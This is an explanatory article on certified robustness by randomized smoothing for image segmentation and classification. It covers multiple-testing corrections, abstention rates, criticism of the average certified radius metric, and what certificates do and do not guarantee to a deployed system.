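Clinical trials that test several hypotheses at once involve the same trade-off. *Informative simultaneous confidence intervals for graphical test procedures* (Brannath, Kluge and Scharpenberg, 2024) explains that confidence bounds matching Holm's decisions stay at the border of the null hypothesis unless every hypothesis is rejected. In SegCertify, a pixel with 100 out of 100 votes would get a bound of only 0.75 if any other pixel abstained. *Informative Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Graphical Group Sequential Test Procedures* (2026) describes the same limitation in trials with interim analyses. Brannath and colleagues construct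 bounds that keep rising with the evidence but reject slightly fewer hypotheses than Holm's method. Holm gains little over Bonferroni on Cityscapes, so this compromise would probably change few pixels.

### Accuracy and abstentions

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 images each from Cityscapes and Pascal Context, a more varied collection with 59 classes. The results below are for a model that processes images at a quarter of their width and height:

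| τ | Votes | σ | Radius | Cityscapes: correct | Cityscapes: abstained | Pascal: correct | Pascal: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 84% | 7% | 33% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 84% | 9% | 34% | 17% |
| 0.75 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 82% | 13% | 23% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 83% | 11% | 29% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 77% | 20% | 10% | 61% |

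Without smoothing, the same noise-trained model labels 87% of Cityscapes pixels and 33% of Pascal pixels correctly. So certification loses little accuracy at small radii, probably because the model would have mislabeled many of the pixels on which it abstains. Much of the loss comes from training with noise, since a model trained without it labels 93% and 59% correctly.

A user who needs a particular radius can raise either τ or σ to reach it. On Cityscapes, τ = 0.95 with σ = 0.25 gives a larger radius, higher accuracy and fewer abstentions than τ = 0.75 with σ = 0.5, but it requires five times as many votes.

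Certifying a Cityscapes image with 100 votes took 70 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for one run of the model. Computing p-values took about 30 of those seconds. The p-value depends only on the vote count, and 100 votes allow only 101 different counts, so a small table computed in advance would replace millions of calculations.

### A coarser label instead of an abstention

Many unstable pixels switch between related classes. If a pixel is labelled "rider" on half the noisy copies and "person" on nearly all the rest, neither class passes the test, but "human" might. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, certify the broader label in such cases.

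The AdaptiveCertify algorithm arranges the classes in a hierarchy and uses the pilot sample to choose a level for each pixel. It chooses a coarser level when the average gap between the model's scores for the top two classes is smaller. It then draws fresh votes, counts each vote for a class as a vote for the group that contains it, and runs SegCertify's test with the same τ, so the radius is unchanged. Choosing either the level or the class from the fresh votes would invalidate the test.

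With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.17, the abstention rates on 100 images from each dataset were:

| Dataset | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| ACDC (driving in bad weather and at night) | 21.8% | 16.4% |
| Pascal Context | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K (171 classes) | 21.7% | 14.2% |

At object boundaries in Cityscapes, abstentions fell from 19.3% to 13.7%.

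Anani and colleagues also measure how informative the certified labels are, because a method could avoid almost all abstentions by using very broad labels. A correct exact class scores 1, and a correct group scores less the more classes it contains. On Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, a group of two scores 0.76. The average score rose by only 0.01 to 0.02 on the four datasets, partly because few pixels move to a coarser level, and partly because some of the pixels that move would have been certified with their exact class.

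### Segmentation certificates from 2025

SegCertify's fixed threshold is still in use. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies it to maps that show which pixels influenced a classifier's decision.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich et al., 2025) avoids sampling by building a network whose output changes by at most a known multiple of any change to its input. One run gives a guaranteed radius for every pixel, with no α to divide. The method can compute either the worst accuracy within a fixed radius or the smallest perturbation that could push accuracy below a chosen level. It also accounts for an attacker having to divide one perturbation among many pixels. If three pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, changing all three takes a perturbation of at least √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.3.

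On Cityscapes images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the network took about 0.1 seconds per image, compared with about a minute for SegCertify. These are the shares of pixels certified as correct, counting abstentions as errors:

| Radius | Massena and colleagues, 1 run | SegCertify, 60 runs | SegCertify, more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81.8% | 53.5% | 83.1% (80 runs) |
| 0.17 | 77.3% | 38.9% | 84.8% (120 runs) |

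SegCertify's poor results with 60 runs come from the correction for a million pixels. With α = 0.001, 60 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 0.55σ, so a radius of 0.17 requires a noise level of at least 0.31. The next level up in the experiment was 0.4, which made the images much harder to label. With 120 votes, a noise level of 0.2 was enough.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal calibration to bound all of a segmentation model's outputs together, which avoids dividing α among the pixels. The researchers report much less conservative results than earlier methods, but their guarantee covers a chosen share of perturbations drawn at random from a specified distribution, and an attacker looks for the rare perturbations outside that share. SegCertify's guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius.

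## Which result should a benchmark or a deployed system report?

A benchmark should report certified accuracy at every radius because its readers will need different radii. This requires finding the largest certified radius of each input. Many papers instead average these radii into one score, which can rank a useless classifier above a useful one. A deployed system usually needs to report only whether an input is certified at one radius, set by the attacks the system must withstand.

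### Where a required radius comes from

A fixed radius makes sense when someone has already decided how large a perturbation the system must tolerate. In safety assurance, as Seferis and colleagues describe it, engineers certify inputs that represent the system's operating conditions and compare each radius with preset acceptance criteria. They must repeat this whenever they update the network.

A fixed radius also makes it easier to compare randomized smoothing with deterministic verifiers, which typically take r as an input. To find the largest radius with a verifier that only returns true or false, Cohen and colleagues ran it inside a binary search, which requires a new verification at every step.

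Comparing a certified radius with the attack it must cover can show that the radius is too small. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) considers an attacker who can change each of a set of traffic features by up to 0.05. Changing all of them by that much gives a Euclidean distance of 0.19 to 0.26. The paper's chosen radii are 0.05 and 0.15, which it acknowledges do not fully cover the attack. Passing the test at 0.15 doesn't show whether an input would also pass at 0.26, but knowing its largest certified radius would.

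If an adaptive procedure tests a single radius r, the useful results are the share of inputs it certifies and the number of votes it needs. Voráček calls comparing robustness curves vacuous in this setting, because the procedure uses no votes to certify anything beyond r.

### From individual radii to a curve

Suppose a test set has five images. The classifier is right on three, with certified radii of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. It misclassifies the fourth with a radius of 1.1 and abstains on the fifth. Certified accuracy is 60% at radius 0, 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 0.8. Plotting it against the radius gives the certified-accuracy curve. Readers can look up the accuracy at the radius they need, and the researchers don't have to justify a single cutoff.

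The average certified radius (ACR) is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9)/5 = 0.34. It equals the area under the curve, because a correctly classified image with radius 0.6 raises the curve by one fifth between 0 and 0.6, which adds 0.6/5 to the area. ACR therefore gives every radius up to the cap the same weight. This is appropriate when all these radii are equally likely to matter, which is true of few applications.

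*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) still chooses each method's noise level by maximising the area under this curve or minimising the average error. Confusingly, it abbreviates certified accuracy at a given radius, the height of the curve, as ACR.

### Why certified accuracy is "approximate"

True certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images on which the smoothed classifier is correct and its prediction stays the same within r. Nobody can compute this exactly, so Cohen and colleagues report the share that CERTIFY classifies correctly and certifies as robust within that radius. They call this approximate certified accuracy because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

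They also derive a correction. If CERTIFY passes Y of m images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy is at least

[Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

The first α allows for the expected share of false certificates, and the next two terms allow for a higher share occurring by chance. With 500 ImageNet images, a measured accuracy of 49%, and α = ρ = 0.001, the lower bound is about 48%. With 10,000 images, it would be 48.8%. Cohen and colleagues found the difference negligible and left the correction out of their main results.

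The bound holds at each radius separately, but because the radii are nested, almost the same bound holds for the whole curve. With probability at least 99.9%, at most five of the 500 images get a false certificate at any radius, so the whole curve is at most one percentage point too high.

The choice of test images matters more. With 500 images drawn at random and an accuracy of 49%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The correction doesn't account for this sampling error because it treats the test set as fixed.

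### Picking r after seeing the results

For a single input, choosing r after seeing the votes is harmless, because one lower bound covers every radius. In a comparison of methods, it can make almost any method look best. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compared seven ways of training the base classifier. Four of them gave these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5:

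| Training | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (ordinary training on noisy images) | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% |
| SmoothAdv (adds adversarial attacks) | 0.684 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 33.7% |
| CAT-RS (treats easy and hard images differently) | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% |

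SmoothAdv is the best of the seven methods at r = 0.25, and CAT-RS is the best at r = 0.5. A researcher promoting either one could report only the radius where it leads. The numbers would be correct, but readers would not learn that the ranking changes with r. SmoothAdv's lead at 0.25 is only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily come from chance differences between training runs.

Fixing r before the experiment prevents this kind of selection, provided that r comes from a real requirement. Otherwise, the whole curve is safer.

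### A constant classifier with a high ACR

ACR avoids the choice of r, but Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it. They begin with a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Noise never changes its answer, so all n votes agree and every input gets the largest possible radius, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). In a test set with K classes, the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the inputs, and the classifier is right on all of those. Its ACR is therefore at least

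(1/K) · σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This grows without limit as n increases. To exceed a given value M, n must be greater than ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). (The paper prints this fraction upside down.)

At σ = 1, the constant classifier needs about 300 votes to reach an ACR of 1 with two classes, but would need about 9 × 10²³ with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. At the usual 100,000 votes, it gets 0.38 on CIFAR-10, less than the 0.534 for Gaussian training at the same noise level. However, raising σ also increases its ACR, without reducing its accuracy, because the classifier ignores its input. At σ = 3 its ACR would be 1.14, higher than that of any CIFAR-10 network in the paper. Comparing methods only at equal σ removes this advantage.

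The number of votes can also change the ranking. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that has p_A = 0.9 for the correct class on every input, using two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001:

| Votes | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 votes, the constant classifier always has the higher ACR. With 100,000 votes, its ACR is 1.91 and the other classifier's is about 1.26. The curves are more informative because they show that the constant classifier certifies half of the inputs correctly up to a radius of 3.81, while the other certifies all of them up to about 1.26. The second classifier is therefore clearly better if the required radius is 1, but it certifies nothing at a radius of 2.

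The constant classifier wins because the radius rises steeply as p_A approaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. At the cap for 100,000 votes, a small increase in p_A adds over 1,000 times as much as the same increase just above 0.5. Below 0.5, an increase adds nothing to the radius unless it takes p_A past 0.5.

The individual radii are still valid, including those of the constant classifier, which really is stable at any distance. The problem is that averaging lets very large radii on some inputs make up for having none on others.

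### Raising ACR by discarding hard images

To see whether the metric had influenced research, Sun and colleagues also surveyed 13 conference papers from 2020 to 2024. Ten customised the base classifier and claimed state-of-the-art results. Seven of the ten based that claim on ACR alone, without better certified accuracy at every radius.

On CIFAR-10, newer training methods left more images with p_A close to 0, and more with p_A close to 1, than Gaussian training did. The size of an image's gradient shows how strongly the image influences training. In networks trained with CAT-RS, the average gradient was 4.28 times as large for easy images (p_A above 0.5) as for hard ones. With Gaussian training, the ratio was 0.45.

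They then tried to raise ACR deliberately by changing Gaussian training in three ways:

1. Partway through training, permanently discard images whose p_A is below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ.
2. Show the remaining images more often the larger their estimated certified radius.
3. Search for noise of the same length as the random noise that makes the network fail, so that easy images still have something to teach it.

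These changes nearly matched or beat the best earlier ACR on CIFAR-10, although training ended with only part of the images:

| σ | Training images kept | Gaussian | CAT-RS | New method, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.561 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.759 |
| 1.0 | 58% | 0.534 | 0.815 | 0.843 |

The paper reports that the method beats every earlier one, based on single runs with average certified radii (ACRs) of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844. In averages over three runs, the method has a clear lead only at σ = 1.0. On ImageNet, a version without the second change achieved 85–96% of the best earlier method's improvement over Gaussian training.

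Discarding images did not always reduce accuracy on the hard ones. At σ = 0.25, discarding used alone raised ACR from 0.486 to 0.515 and barely changed accuracy at radius 0, which went from 81.3% to 81.2%. The search for difficult noise, also used alone, lowered that accuracy to 76.7%. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 51.5% to 46.8%.

There seems to be no published rebuttal, but the paper's own results provide a partial one. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the envelope curve, the best certified accuracy of any noise level at each radius. By that measure, CAT-RS beats Gaussian training at every radius they list except 0:

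| Radius | Gaussian, best σ | CAT-RS, best σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 38.5% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 19.3% |

So the research aimed at a higher ACR also produced better classifiers for most fixed radii, and Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made progress. Their argument against ranking classifiers by ACR still holds, because the score doesn't reveal the loss of accuracy at small radii.

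### Reporting the distribution of p_A

When the number of votes varies, Sun and colleagues propose publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated from 100,000 votes per image. Anyone can then calculate the certified accuracy with fewer votes per image without running the network. Seferis and colleagues point out why this is useful: the accuracy lost by using fewer votes depends on the radius, the model and the dataset.

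With r = 0.5, σ = 1, 100 votes and α = 0.01, an image needs 81 votes for its class to pass. Sun and colleagues predict a certified accuracy of 31.6% because their network's p_A is at least 0.81 on 31.6% of the test images. This prediction is approximate, since an image with p_A = 0.81 passes about half the time and one with p_A = 0.78 passes over a quarter of the time. Averaging the chance of passing over all test images would be more accurate and just as easy.

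For a single noise level, the distribution of p_A across inputs contains the same information as the certified-accuracy curve from the same votes, since each radius corresponds to one value of p_A. A benchmark that already publishes its curve, σ, n and α would gain little by adding the distribution. The distribution must also use the probability of the correct class. If it used the most common class among the votes, a constant classifier would appear perfect, with p_A = 1 on every input.

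Sun and colleagues would call one model better than another only if, for every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its images lies above that value. This rule leaves many pairs unranked. At σ = 0.5, for example, it ranks CAT-RS above SmoothMix, another method, but doesn't rank CAT-RS against Gaussian training. A user who needs a particular radius can still choose between CAT-RS and Gaussian training.

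### What neither result tells a deployed system

People running a benchmark know the correct label of every image and that nobody has tampered with it, but people running a deployed system know neither. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates may therefore provide "more security theater than actual security", because a certified prediction can be wrong and the input may already be an adversarial example.

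The attacker may also use a type of perturbation that the certificate doesn't cover. An ordinary Euclidean certificate is unlikely to cover small rotations, and it gives little protection against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. The standard ImageNet input has 150,528 pixel values, so changing each by one brightness level out of 255 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.52. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers a uniform change of at most a third of a level. On a much smaller CIFAR-10 image, the same radius covers up to 2.3 levels.

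Even for the right type of perturbation, a radius is hard to interpret without knowing the data. Cullen and colleagues note that a ball of radius 2 might contain every other clean sample in a dataset or none of them. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. In their view, the only reliable information a deployed system can act on is that an input has no certificate.

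### Certifying the input that arrives

A certificate at a fixed radius r is useful to a deployed system if r matches the threat. If an attacker can move an image by less than r, a certificate at r for the image the system receives also covers the original image, so both get the same class. The system cannot tell whether anyone altered the image, but it doesn't need to. If the answer is wrong, the classifier would have been wrong on the original too, and ordinary testing can estimate how often that happens.

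Cullen and colleagues concede that the prediction stays constant against attackers with a known limit, but object that the prediction may still be wrong and that the certificate does not detect the attack. Both points are true, but a certified adversarial example is a danger only if its radius is smaller than the perturbation that produced it. Comparing each radius with the attacker's limit excludes such cases, apart from the sampling error α. This argument fails if the limit is unknown or the attacker can exceed it.

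The benchmark figure at r overstates this kind of protection. A perturbation of length r can reduce the population radius by up to r, so an image needs an original radius of about 2r to be sure of still passing the test after an attack. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy is 46% at r = 0.5 and 37% at r = 1.0. If a system acts only on answers certified at 0.5, an attacker limited to perturbations of length 0.5 could make it withhold its answer on some of the 46%. Only about 37% of images would be safe from this, or slightly fewer because the test needs some margin. The system therefore needs a fallback, such as sending uncertified inputs to a person.

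An attacker may also be able to submit the same image to a deployed system repeatedly. At α = 0.001, an altered image just short of the threshold for a wrong class could get a false certificate about once in 1,000 submissions. If the system draws new noise each time, the probability of at least one false certificate in 1,000 submissions is up to 63%. A benchmark doesn't have this problem because it certifies each image once. A deployed system can limit repeated submissions or use a much smaller α, which requires relatively few extra votes.

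If a deployed system reveals the certified radius around an input, an attacker knows not to search within it. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A yes-or-no answer at one radius reveals less than the largest certified radius, although an attacker could still learn more by submitting many altered copies of the input.
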